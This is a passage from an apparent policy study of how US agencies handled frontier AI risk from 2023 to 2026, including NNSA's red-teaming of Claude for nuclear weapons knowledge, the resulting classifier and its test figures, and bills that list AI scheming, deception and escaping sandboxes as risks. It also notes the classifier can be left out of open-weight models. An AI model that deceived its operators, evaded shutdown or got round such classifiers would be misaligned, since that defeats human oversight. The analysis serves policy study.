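The board's one major product built on earlier advice from the department's staff. In November 2023, two weeks after Biden's order, CISA published an AI roadmap that covered its own use of AI, the security of AI systems and the use of AI to attack infrastructure. On 29 April 2024 the department issued guidelines on AI risks for infrastructure operators. DHS (2024) presented the guidelines and the completed weapons report as work for the order's 180-day deadline. The guidelines were for companies that used AI, and encouraged them to build a culture of managing its risks.

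On 14 November 2024 the department released the *Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure*, which it had written in consultation with the board. Morrison Foerster (2025) describes it as the first AI framework specific to American critical infrastructure. It was entirely voluntary. The department and CISA sorted the dangers into attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in the way people design or install AI. They then made recommendations to five groups:

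| Group | Main recommendations |
|---|---|
| Cloud and computing providers | Check the hardware and software supply chain, look for vulnerabilities, encrypt data, keep backups, and give customers a way to report suspicious activity |
| AI developers | Look for dangerous capabilities; test for bias, failures and vulnerabilities; support independent assessment of models that pose heightened risks |
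| Infrastructure owners and operators | Keep people involved in consequential decisions, protect AI systems from attack, and tell the public how they use AI |
| Civil society | Educate the public and policymakers, and work with developers on standards |
| Governments | Fund responsible uses of AI, improve public services, and avoid discrimination and invasions of privacy |

Frontier risk appears mainly in the recommendations to developers. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the department recommended that developers have a strategy for identifying capabilities linked to autonomous activity, the physical and life sciences, and cybersecurity. These categories correspond roughly to loss of control, weapons and cyberattacks. The department also recommended that developers make sure their models reflect human values and goals, which AI researchers call alignment. It was asking developers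 to check for the same dangers that Biden had just assigned the NIST institute to test for.

The recommendation had two limits. It concerned capabilities that could affect critical infrastructure when someone deploys a model in a high-risk setting, which does not easily cover a person at home asking a chatbot for help with a pathogen. It also did not require developers to tell the department what they found, even if the findings were alarming. The rule BIS had proposed two months earlier would have required them to hand over the results of relevant tests.

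The advice was more useful to infrastructure operators. A water company that wants to let software adjust chemical doses could learn from it that a person should approve consequential changes, senior managers should be involved in the decision, and the supplier should provide enough information for the company to assess the risk itself. These are sensible precautions against a narrower harm, and they would apply equally to systems much less capable than a frontier model.

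The department published the framework nine days after Trump won the presidential election. Morrison Foerster thought the next administration might continue the effort, because protecting infrastructure and supply chains had been a theme of Trump's first term. It also thought companies might adopt the recommendations as an industry standard whatever the government did.

### The report on weapons

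The department's most direct work on frontier risk came from a different group, the Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office. In late April 2024 the office finished the 24-page report on AI and weapons that the 2023 executive order required, and the department published it on 21 June, as MeriTalk reported. The office had consulted AI laboratories, companies that evaluate models, think tanks and the Energy Department.

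The DHS report concluded that wider access to AI could help hostile people plan and carry out attacks, mainly by reducing the expertise they needed. An attacker needs a laboratory as well as information to make a weapon. Nextgov/FCW's *DHS report details AI's potential to amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024) notes the department's concern that "cloud labs", which run experiments for remote customers, could reduce that obstacle too, possibly while hiding the customer's identity.

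Mary Ellen Callahan, who led the office, said in a 2024 interview on Audioboom that AI had not yet made it easier to create a chemical or biological threat, and that the office wanted safeguards in place before it did. She told FedScoop, in *DHS official*, that people compared ChatGPT to having an undergraduate biology student on your shoulder, and that some expected later models to be more like a graduate student. She estimated that the risk of a harmful digital design being physically produced was three to five years away. These judgements were about the models of early 2024, which were far less capable than today's.

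The recommendations covered several points at which someone could intervene:

- Keep some data out of training. Officials would set criteria for removing or protecting sensitive data, such as genetic sequences linked to toxicity, in public databases that developers might use.
- Check who is asking. Suppliers of high-risk tools and services would verify their customers' identities.
- Test models before release. Outside evaluators would follow a standard framework, with set lines of questioning and thresholds for "unacceptably dangerous responses".
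- Prepare the testers. Evaluators with background checks or security clearances would receive training on particular materials and methods of attack.
- Release models in stages. Developers would decide separately how much of their source code and model weights to share.
- Report problems afterwards. Developers would report hazards they discovered after release, with "safe harbor" protection for people who disclosed vulnerabilities.

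Removing data from training offers limited protection. Callahan acknowledged that it would be very hard to protect what was already on the internet. She was more hopeful about the subscription databases that biologists and chemists use, whose owners could demand more information from customers. The testing proposal was also incomplete. FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges* reported that it was unclear what the evaluation standards would involve. The hard part of writing such a standard is deciding which answers would give an attacker real help.

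None of the recommendations was binding. Callahan told FedScoop that the office was not leading with regulation, because both Mayorkas and Biden thought AI rules might only address past problems. She preferred to look for ways to use existing laws, including those on export controls, intellectual property and foreign investment. A department spokesperson said the office would include AI in its regular threat assessments and its purchasing, and would pursue the recommendations through existing groups led by the White House.

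Callahan's office also concentrated on chemical and biological weapons, because so much of the relevant information is public, and "ceded" radiological and nuclear questions to a classified parallel report by the Energy Department. This is close to what Halperin's theory predicts, since nuclear weapons are central to the Energy Department's work. But the White House had asked the Energy Department for that report, so Callahan may have had little claim to those questions.

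The report did not lead to a testing programme inside DHS. The 2024 memorandum left unclassified chemical and biological testing to the NIST institute and gave DHS only a supporting role in classified work. Wilson's executives might have welcomed this arrangement because it let the department contribute knowledge without being responsible for the results.

The office that wrote about weapons risks from frontier AI no longer exists. *DHS CWMD Office to Close* (Coyle, 2026), a post on a specialist chemical security blog, reports that Congress used the department's 2026 spending bill to divide the office's staff, money and duties among other parts of DHS. Its training staff moved to the Federal Emergency Management Agency, and a civil service coordinator replaced the assistant secretary who had led it. Coyle thought some of the transfers made sense but expected the subject to lose influence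 in the department. The following month Trump rescinded the 2024 memorandum, which had given DHS its main assignment to help test frontier AI for weapons risks.

### How the board ended

The board ended in two steps. The first came on 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office, when Acting Secretary Benjamine Huffman dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees. His memo, which Reuters saw, cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources" and to putting national security first. The dismissals do not appear to have been a judgment on AI, since WorkBoat reported that they included members of nine committees that advise the Coast Guard on matters such as towing safety and the training of mariners.

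After the memo, the board still existed but had no members, and a new Secretary could have appointed her own. Mayorkas had done that with the Homeland Security Advisory Council, dismissing its members and then reconstituting it. In a letter of 29 January, published by the Senate Homeland Security Committee (2025), a senator accepted that every president has a right to his own advisers but called it "brash and shortsighted" to dismiss all the existing ones without replacements ready. The senator added that Congress had required some of the committees by law.

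Secretary Kristi Noem abolished the board effective 7 March. DHS's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) also ended seven other bodies, including councils on universities, tribal affairs, science and data privacy. The notice cites only one policy, Trump's 19 February order on shrinking the federal bureaucracy, and does not discuss AI. It also invokes the Federal Advisory Committee Act, from which the board was exempt. That probably made no legal difference, since the notice also cites the provision under which Mayorkas had created the board.

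Noem's termination of the board may partly reflect a judgment on AI. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, the department renewed the Homeland Security Advisory Council on 5 March, two days before the board's termination took effect, though with 35 members instead of 40. Someone therefore chose to keep the council but not the board. The AI board also came from the revoked 2023 executive order, whose results White House advisers were then reviewing.

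The rest of the list makes this explanation less convincing. Noem also abolished the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, through which CISA and private companies had worked together on cybersecurity. *Noem moves to disband current structure for coordinating with critical infrastructure partners* (Friedman, 2025) quotes the department's statement that each of the eight committees had "fulfilled its purpose". Officials willing to abolish a central part of CISA's relations with industry needed no special objection to AI to abolish a ten-month-old board. Most likely, they cut the AI board as part of a general clear-out, and nobody with influence thought it worth saving.

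The board lasted only a few weeks after the President withdrew the order behind it, which fits the theory that politicians decide the fate of such bodies. Carpenter would also expect this outcome, because the board had famous members but no testing staff and no expertise that the government would lose by closing it. Its members could still talk to officials whenever they liked.

### CISA's cuts and its AI duties

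CISA lost nearly 1,000 employees, about a third of its workforce, in the first half of 2025. To justify the cuts, White House officials accused the agency of being a hub of a "Censorship Industrial Complex" and said they wanted it to return to its core mission of defending federal networks and working with infrastructure companies, according to ITPro's *US lawmakers say CISA cuts raise ‘serious concerns’*. These stated reasons had little to do with AI. A person familiar with Trump's thinking gave a more personal reason in Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026), saying that Trump associated CISA with its former director Chris Krebs, who had vouched for the security of the 2020 election.

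The cuts still damaged CISA's work on AI. Many of its AI security specialists left, and its chief AI officer, who departed in 2025, had not been replaced by May 2026. Other agencies received early access to Anthropic's Mythos model, but CISA did not. One industry source described the agency to Axios as "at the table, not in the game". Companies were also unsure whom to contact at CISA with information about threats. Some experts had doubted CISA's effectiveness at protecting infrastructure even before the cuts.

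Trump's 2026 executive order gave CISA several new tasks. The agency had to work with White House officials on guidance to speed up the defence of civilian federal networks and expand services that use AI to find and stop attacks. It also had to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain defensive tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Covered frontier models are those that the NSA's director finds to have reached a set level of hacking ability. CISA was also to help the Treasury Department set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities and take part in the classified benchmarking of models.

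Acting director Nick Andersen presented all this as a vote of confidence in CISA. He told a conference that anyone who searched the order for the agency's name would "see us all over that executive order". Cybersecurity Dive reported that he promised federal agencies access to AI platforms and binding directives on how to manage vulnerabilities. Civilian agencies must obey these directives, but they cover only the government's own networks and do not apply to developers.

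The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) pointed out that the order did not explain how CISA would find the staff for this work, and that the agency had gone without a Senate-confirmed leader since Trump took office. The White House's latest budget proposal would have cut CISA's funding by a further $707 million and eliminated as many as 766 jobs, though these figures are weak evidence of what the agency's own officials wanted.

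Department officials, however, spoke of hiring. In March, Andersen said he wanted about 300 "mission-critical" hires. On 3 June, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told a congressional hearing that the agency probably needed around 2,800 people, according to Broadband Breakfast's *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing*. Later that month he promised to refill about 600 jobs. Smalley's *CISA head says agency must change quickly* (2026) reported that by 9 September roughly 250 recruits were waiting for security clearances. Five Democrats on the House Homeland Security Committee had asked Congress's auditors to study the cuts, complaining that lawmakers knew too little about them, according to Geller's *House Democrats ask GAO to study CISA workforce cuts* (2026).

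CISA was also rebuilding its links with industry. Geller's *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (2026) describes a new structure for coordinating with companies, eighteen months after Noem abolished the old one. It also describes a nearly complete regulation on reporting cyber incidents. Under that regulation, the government would receive information from organisations that suffer attacks, including attacks that used AI, but it would not learn what a new model could do before someone used it.

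Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that in October CISA and the NSA led the release of voluntary guidance urging frontier developers to strengthen the sandboxes (isolated computer environments) in which they test models, and to prevent models from escaping. This is the closest CISA has come to addressing loss of control. The two agencies treated a model's escape as a breach of computer security, a subject their staff already understood.

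CISA nevertheless had no visible part in the White House's new AI task force at the beginning of October, and it was still absent a month later. Experts quoted in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) thought the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA, the agency that knew them best. *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that a strategy CISA released in late October set out a year of reviews of its services and a sharper focus on threats to critical infrastructure. Around 1 December, CISA issued advice on repelling attacks that use AI agents, according to a headline in *Cyber Security Headlines, Official Warnings and Threat Levels*.

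## The Energy Department and its nuclear weapons laboratories

Homeland Security's weapons office left nuclear questions to the Energy Department, which maintains the country's nuclear warheads and funds research on energy and the physical sciences. Between 2023 and 2025, the department's leaders promoted an AI programme priced at $2.4 billion a year, most of which would have gone to building AI for scientists and security agencies. Congress never passed the bill for the programme. Separately, the department's weapons experts tested whether Anthropic's chatbot Claude could help someone make a nuclear bomb, and their tests led to a safeguard that Anthropic put into use.

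### Why an energy department

The department's case rested on its 17 national laboratories, some of which date from the Manhattan Project. In *Chairman Manchin's Opening Statement During a Full Committee Hearing* (2023), Joe Manchin, who then chaired the Senate's energy committee, said the laboratories had more than 70,000 workers. He also said the department managed more scientific data than any other agency and had developed thousands of AI applications in the previous decade.

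The laboratories also had very fast computers. In May 2022 Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, became the fastest in the world when it reached 10¹⁸ operations per second. At that speed it would need 10⁸ seconds, or a little over three years, to perform the 10²⁶ training operations at which the 2023 executive order required a company to report a model. Training would take less time than this, because it uses less precise arithmetic, which Frontier can do faster. *DOE proposes AI to accelerate energy research* (Dabbs, 2024) quotes a department fact sheet saying that parts of the government's AI capabilities "currently lag industry".

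The department had no competitor on nuclear weapons. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-independent agency inside it, holds the secret data about how the warheads work. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes information about weapon design secret by default, whoever produces it, and passing it on without permission can be a crime. An AI developer therefore can't lawfully run the most useful tests of a model's nuclear weapons knowledge alone, though it can hire biologists to judge the model's answers about pathogens, since much of the relevant knowledge is in journals. Testing models for nuclear weapons knowledge is one of the clearest examples in this subject of the unique service that Carpenter thinks an agency needs.

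### The FASST proposal

The department proposed a major AI initiative before Biden gave it any orders about frontier models. Deputy Secretary David Turk described the proposal, called Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security, and Technology (FASST), at a Senate hearing on 7 September 2023. According to AIP's *Manchin Seeks to Expand DOE Role in AI Research*, Turk said the idea came partly from a report that six of the laboratories published that summer. Rick Stevens, a computer scientist at Argonne National Laboratory and a lead author of the report, told the committee that no other agency was as well suited to lead the development of AI for science and national security.

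This counts as a claim by its date, since the 2023 executive order came nearly eight weeks later, and the scientists had started before the executives. But it was mainly a claim to a role in building AI. When Manchin asked what the department could do about safety and security, Turk was much more modest. WV Press quotes him as saying that it could be "incredibly helpful working with others", such as the Defense Department and the Department of Health and Human Services. He pointed out that the laboratories already worked for many other agencies.

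Manchin was more ambitious on the department's behalf. He described an exercise in which students at MIT without scientific training had asked chatbots for help in causing a pandemic. Within an hour the chatbots had suggested four pathogens and named companies that were unlikely to screen orders for synthetic DNA. He concluded that Congress should expand what the department already had "rather than creating duplicate new programs at other agencies", in AIP's version of his words. (His prepared text has "duplicative".)

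Manchin can't have been objecting to the NIST institute, which the Commerce Secretary announced almost two months later. He repeated the argument at a hearing in September 2024. In *Chairman Manchin’s Opening Statement for the Full Committee Hearing*, he said that building on the laboratories would avoid duplication, and that his bill would have them "verify the safety of new large language models". But a few weeks earlier the institute had signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to do that, so on this point his bill risked duplicating an existing programme. His argument was stronger for supercomputers and nuclear secrets, which would have been very expensive to reproduce elsewhere. He also had an institutional interest, because his committee oversaw the Energy Department and not NIST.

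Manchin and the Republican Lisa Murkowski introduced their bill on 10 July 2024. The department published a road map for FASST six days later. As Utility Dive reported, the road map depended on the bill for its money, $2.4 billion a year for five years, or $12 billion in total. Neither document shows whether the department had suggested the figure. The U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), numbered S. 4664, divided the programme into four parts:

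| Part | What the department would build or do | Work on safety or security |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Collect and prepare scientific data for training AI | Rules for handling classified and unclassified data |
| Computing | Buy and develop supercomputers, efficient hardware and test facilities | Screen suppliers |
| Models | Build general-purpose models for science and national security | Research on risks and alignment; AI defences against weapons and infrastructure threats; ways to release models responsibly |
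| Applications | Adapt models to particular scientific, energy and security problems | None specified |

Most of this is construction. Even in the part about models, the safety research largely concerned the department's own systems or the use of AI to defend against other threats. *Murkowski, Manchin Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Advance Department of Energy AI Research* (2024), from Sen. Murkowski's office, quotes Murkowski on speeding up permits for energy and mineral projects in Alaska, and Manchin on keeping the country a superpower in energy and security. The bill included a separate programme on AI risks but gave it no budget of its own.

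The bill set only two minimum sums. At least eight research centres at the laboratories would each receive at least $30 million a year, or $240 million together, and at least a tenth of the money, another $240 million, would go to education and training. If the two did not overlap, the Secretary of Energy could have divided the remaining $1.92 billion among computers, data, models and risk work in almost any proportion, so the share for safety could have been a third or almost nothing.

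Niskanen's theory predicts a request this large, though it is hard to say whose budget was growing. Contractors run almost all of the national laboratories, so the department's headquarters would have passed most of the money on. Dunleavy's theory therefore suggests that the laboratories would push harder for the money than headquarters would. The order of events is consistent with this, since the six laboratories published their report before Turk made the proposal.

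### 240 to 1

The bill's annual figure for FASST was 240 times the NIST institute's $10 million a year. The ratio roughly shows how much more money senators were willing to propose for building AI than Congress was willing to spend on testing it, but it is a poor measure of how much either agency would have spent on frontier risk.

The institute's $10 million and FASST's $2.4 billion are hard to compare, partly because Congress provided the first in annual spending laws, while the second was only an authorisation in a bill that never passed. The institute also needs only testers and some computing time, while FASST included supercomputers, scientific data and 500 new researchers. The bill's risk programme is a closer match for the institute. It would have equalled the institute's budget if it had received about 0.4 per cent of the FASST money, and would have had twelve times as much if it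 had received 5 per cent.

### The two versions of the bill

The risk programme covered more of frontier risk than anything Biden had assigned to the Energy Department. The Secretary would have to "evaluate and mitigate" the safety and security risks of AI systems, after consulting Commerce, Homeland Security, the Defense Department, the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence. The programme's one specific product was a taxonomy, or organised list, of risks relevant to the department's missions. It had to include seven abilities of AI:

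- producing information at a given level of classification
- helping to produce information about nuclear weapons
- helping to create chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, or threats to infrastructure and energy security
- helping to write malware or create other serious cyber threats
- undermining public trust in AI or in national security
- deceiving a human operator or computer system, or acting against an operator's goals
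- acting autonomously in ways that conflict with human intentions

The last two are forms of loss of control. In July 2024 no agency had a clear duty to deal with it, and the bill would have given that duty to the Energy Department, which has a large scientific workforce and secure facilities. But the sponsors asked only for a taxonomy and a general programme, and did not say which models the department should test or how it would obtain unreleased ones from developers.

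The energy committee sent the bill to the full Senate on 21 November 2024 with the entire text replaced. In the U.S. Senate's second version, the money had gone:

| | July 2024 | November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Money for FASST | $2.4 billion a year for five years | No amount |
| Minimum for each research centre | $30 million a year | None |
| Share for education and training | At least 10 per cent | None |
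| New researchers | At least 500 | At least 500 |
| Listed AI risks | Seven | Nine |
| Foreign visitors to the laboratories | Not covered | Counterintelligence advice and quarterly reports to Congress |

The two new risks were the compromise of an AI system's data by hackers and any "other emerging or unforeseen risk" that the Secretary identified. The second would have let the department widen the programme without going back to Congress. The department's duties therefore grew even though the promised money had been removed. Lawmakers may have dropped the figure, as they often do, to make the bill easier to pass and leave the argument about money to the appropriations committees. The only authorisation left in the text was for an unspecified sum to review foreign visitors, which John Barrasso, the committee's senior Republican, had focused on at the 2023 hearing.

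The bill died when that Congress ended in January 2025. Manchin left the Senate at the same time.

### Testing Claude for nuclear secrets

The department was doing more about frontier risk than FASST promised. In April 2024 NNSA experts began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet, then a current Anthropic model, to find out whether people could use it to help develop nuclear weapons. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) first reported the exercises that November. By then the testers had moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the pilot was due to run until February 2025. They used the model in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model.

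The secure environment let NNSA staff ask questions they could not lawfully type into a public chatbot, because a well-informed question can reveal a secret. It also kept people without clearances from seeing the model's replies, some of which might have been correct. But the secrecy prevents outsiders from checking the work. Anthropic has described how the NNSA tested its models but not what the testers learned about Claude's knowledge of weapons.

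These exercises began six months before the 2024 memorandum made the department responsible for nuclear and radiological tests, but the 2023 executive order had already told the department to develop tools for evaluating nuclear and other threats from AI. Testing a particular company's model went a little further than planning and building tools, so the NNSA was mostly carrying out an assignment, while perhaps claiming slightly more responsibility than it had been given.

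The U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024) lists seven duties for the department under the memorandum. Nuclear testing comes first, but only two of the seven are about testing models. The others include designing large computing facilities, protecting the supply chain, recruiting staff and easing permits for AI infrastructure. The announcement ends by promoting FASST.

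After a year of red-teaming, the NNSA and Anthropic began to build a defence in the form of a classifier, an AI system that sorts content into categories. Anthropic announced the classifier on 21 August 2025 and explained how they had made it. NNSA staff used what they had learned to list signs that a conversation was about developing nuclear weapons rather than nuclear energy, medicine or policy. They kept the list at a level of secrecy that allowed them to share it with Anthropic, whose staff used it to build a classifier that could label conversations as they happened.

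The partners tested the classifier on artificial prompts because the NNSA could not share classified examples and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations. Anthropic generated more than 300 of these prompts, some harmless and some not, from examples supplied by the NNSA, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons*. Anthropic ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked the labels. The company then made corrections and repeated the process.

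In this test the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the questions about nuclear weapons and did not flag any harmless ones. Overall, 96.2 per cent of its labels were correct. Its only errors were the 5.2 per cent of weapons questions it missed, so if *p* is the share of prompts about weapons, 0.052 × *p* = 0.038 and *p* is about 0.73. With 300 prompts, that would be roughly 220 about weapons, of which it missed 11 or 12, and 80 harmless ones.

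Eighty harmless prompts provide only weak evidence that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flagged nearly 4 per cent of such prompts would still have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none of them. Even a much lower rate would be a problem in ordinary use, where almost nobody asks how to build a bomb. Suppose that 100 conversations in a million are dangerous and that the classifier wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It would catch about 95 of the dangerous conversations but also raise about 10,000 false alarms.

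The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic used it on real conversations. It flagged some that were only about events in the Middle East, which had put nuclear weapons in the news. Anthropic dealt with these through a second step, in which another system summarises several flagged conversations together and so has more context. The classifier also caught deliberately alarming questions that some of Anthropic's own testers put to Claude without knowing that the classifier was running.

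When Anthropic made its announcement, the classifier was monitoring only part of Claude's traffic. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) noted that it is hard for a company to tell a nuclear researcher from someone who wants a bomb. The classifier addresses that problem but does not remove any knowledge from the model. It would not help with a model whose weights anyone can download, since users who run their own copy can leave the classifier out. Anthropic planned to share the method with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but none of them had to adopt it.

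The classifier is the best evidence that the NNSA wanted this work. The 2023 order had also called for the department to develop guardrails against the risks it found, but Trump revoked that order before the partners started on the classifier. The 2024 memorandum, still in force, directed the department to test models but did not obviously require it to help build a company's safeguards. Halperin's theory explains this well. Weapons scientists were protecting weapons secrets from a new kind of leak, and they showed no comparable interest in whether a model might deceive its operators.

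It is unclear whether the testing continues. Anthropic wrote in August 2025 that it was still working with the NNSA on evaluations, but Trump's June 2026 memorandum ended the department's published duty to carry them out.

### Data centres and the Genesis Mission

The department also had an interest in AI because of its demand for electricity. Utility Dive cited a May 2024 estimate by the Electric Power Research Institute that data centres could use 9 per cent of the electricity generated in the United States by 2030, about twice their share at the time. Manchin told his committee in 2024 that new power plants were waiting an average of five years to connect to the grid. His bill would have had the department study demand from data centres, and the 2024 memorandum directed it to lead efforts to speed up permits for AI infrastructure. Under Trump, the department went further and in July 2025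 chose four of its own sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, where companies could build data centres and power plants. A power shortage can cause blackouts, a narrower harm than frontier risk, but building more capacity does nothing to reduce frontier risk and may bring more powerful models sooner.

In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order, aiming to use AI to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. FedScoop describes it as an Energy Department-led effort to link supercomputers and AI in a national research platform. In the department's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations*, the mission's director, Darío Gil, presents it as a way to deliver scientific discovery. Asianet Newsable reported that OpenAI and Nvidia were among the companies that joined. By July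 2026 partners had promised more than $800 million in support, according to U.S. Department of Energy (2026), and several other departments had joined, including Defense, Transportation and the Interior.

Much of this resembles FASST, with its scientific data, supercomputers and models for researchers. The department had proposed such a programme in 2023 but failed to get it through Congress, and a President of the other party then ordered something similar. The department appears to have obtained by order what it had first sought for itself, as Pinchot did with the forests. The resemblance does not prove that the department persuaded the White House, since using AI for science was popular in both parties. The stated aim did not include the risk programme that Manchin and Murkowski had attached to FASST.

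An agreement with NIST shows the same change of emphasis. In 2024 the Energy and Commerce departments agreed that the national laboratories would lend technical expertise to the AI Safety Institute. Bennet (2026), in *NIST, DOE Office of Science Sign MOU to Advance AI Efforts*, says the departments' plans included assessing how AI models could affect public safety, particularly through risks to energy security and critical infrastructure. On 4 August 2026 NIST signed a new memorandum of understanding with the Energy Department's Office of Science under the Genesis Mission. NIST lists biotechnology, quantum science and new materials as areas for cooperation. It says two of its own projects will contribute, one using AI to increase drone production tenfold in two years and the other developing AI agents that detect cyberattacks on power grids, water plants and hospitals and repair the damage.

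The second project has some bearing on frontier risk because it defends against attacks that frontier models might make easier. But the announcement does not mention frontier model testing or the NIST institute that does it. The new agreement does not cancel the 2024 one, and laboratory staff may still be helping with evaluations.

### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

On 29 September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill that would give the department a much more demanding role. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), S. 2938, would require the department to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program within 90 days and make developers take part.

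The bill covers any system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in the 2023 executive order. The Secretary could propose a different definition, but Congress would have to approve it by resolution, which makes the threshold slow to change as developers learn to do more with less computing. On request, developers would have to give the department whatever it needed for the programme, which could include a model's code, training data and weights. Nobody could release a system, even as a free download, without complying. The fine for a violation would be at least $1 million a day, compared with a maximum of $10,000 for refusing to answer the Commerce Department's 2024 survey.

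Developers would have to take part in the tests, and the department would give them a formal report on the risks it found, but they could release a model even if the report was bad. However, the department would decide which materials it needed, and a developer couldn't release anything until it had supplied them. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) called this a de facto regulatory scheme that would certainly become active regulation.

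The bill centres on loss of control. The department would collect data on the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", which include loss-of-control scenarios, scheming, use of AI as a weapon by an adversary, and threats to critical infrastructure. Scheming means deceiving human designers or operators, for example by hiding abilities or trying to get round a shutdown mechanism. The bill defines loss of control much more loosely, to include both a system that undermines oversight and one that simply "behaves contrary to its instruction". A chatbot that answers in English when told to use French would technically qualify. Testers would need a narrower working definition to get useful data.

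The testing would be classified. Red teams would have to be as skilled as sophisticated attackers, and the department would arrange independent and blind evaluations where feasible. Within 360 days, the department would have to propose to Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight, and update it every year. If artificial superintelligence seemed likely to arise, the department would also have to propose ways to prevent or manage it, "including potential nationalization". The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

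The bill authorises no money for the programme, so the department would have to fund it from its existing budget, at the expense of other work, until Congress appropriated more. The department's secure facilities and experience with Claude would help it test models for nuclear knowledge. They would help less with detecting scheming, which the developers and a few specialised evaluators knew far more about. FASST would have given the department computers and scientists, whereas this bill would give it inspections to carry out, disputes with powerful companies and an instruction to consider nationalising them. The executives Wilson describes would decline such a task, and the officials Niskanen describes would have little reason to want one that came without a budget.

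The department also has a conflict of interest, because through the Genesis Mission it is a partner of companies that it would have to inspect. Its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, both promoted and regulated civilian nuclear power. Congress split up the commission in 1974, partly because those two jobs conflicted. Congress could repeat the mistake of combining conflicting jobs if it gives the department the evaluation programme without separating that programme from Genesis.

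The bill has made little progress. The Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee on the day its sponsors introduced it, and LegisLetter's *S. 2938* records no later action. In September 2026 Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders to press for a vote. They argued that AI agents hacking into public websites had shown the danger was real and that industry-led evaluations were not enough. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled no action on AI before the November elections, and that Trump dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a hoax. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so the sponsors would need support from many more colleagues in both parties.

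At least one other bill, a much wider draft from Sen. Blackburn's office, includes an evaluation programme with the same name. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported at the end of September that broader negotiations had stalled and that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a joint bill before the election.

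## The Defense Department's AI offices

The Defense Department was signing contracts with AI companies while senators proposed that the Energy Department inspect them. The Defense Department's main AI office exists to get useful software to soldiers, analysts and clerks. When the department's officials wrote about safe AI, they mostly meant weapons working as intended, people staying responsible for the use of force, and computer systems that an enemy can't break into. They seldom discussed what an outsider might do with a frontier model, or what a model might do without human direction. The National Security Agency is part of the department but acted separately.

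### An office for adoption

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) replaced the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which the department had set up in 2018 to turn AI research into working military tools. The center reported to the department's chief information officer. In December 2021 Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks ordered a successor that would report directly to her. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) lists the duties she gave it, all of which concern the department's own use of AI: writing strategy and policy for data and AI, removing obstacles to their use, building shared infrastructure, spreading proven software, and sending technical help in a crisis.

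In its first years, the office lacked clear authority even over that. The DoD Office of Inspector General found that two of its founding documents were still drafts in June 2024, and that other parts of the department did not know exactly what the office was responsible for. Its leaders may have been reluctant to take on a new task outside the department while their role inside it was unsettled.

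In August 2025 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg moved the CDAO down a level, placing it under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. He said this carried out the AI Action Plan's instruction to drive AI adoption. The Congressional Research Service calls the move an effective demotion. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the Joint Center's first director, thought it signaled to the armed forces that AI was not a priority. Supporters replied that an AI office sitting beside the department's engineers could get new tools to the battlefield faster. Both sides wanted faster adoption and disagreed only about how to achieve it. A discouraging precedent was the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology and had once reported to the same under secretary. Senior officials reportedly thought that arrangement had reduced the unit's influence, and Congress later required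 it to report directly to the Secretary.

Radha Plumb, who ran the CDAO at the end of Biden's term, left in January 2025. Doug Matty led it for most of that year, and Cameron Stanley followed in 2026. On 13 November 2026 the department renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, in line with Trump's order on terminology. Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) quotes Stanley as saying that the office's mission was to ensure "decisive military superiority across every domain".

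Outsiders then found it harder to learn who was in charge. In *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, Vincent (2026) reported that the redesigned website named only Stanley and a deputy. Spokespeople would not confirm who ran the Maven Smart System, a platform built by Palantir that commanders use to follow a battle and combine intelligence. A former military official told Vincent that this secrecy made misuse of AI more likely.

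### Task Force Lima

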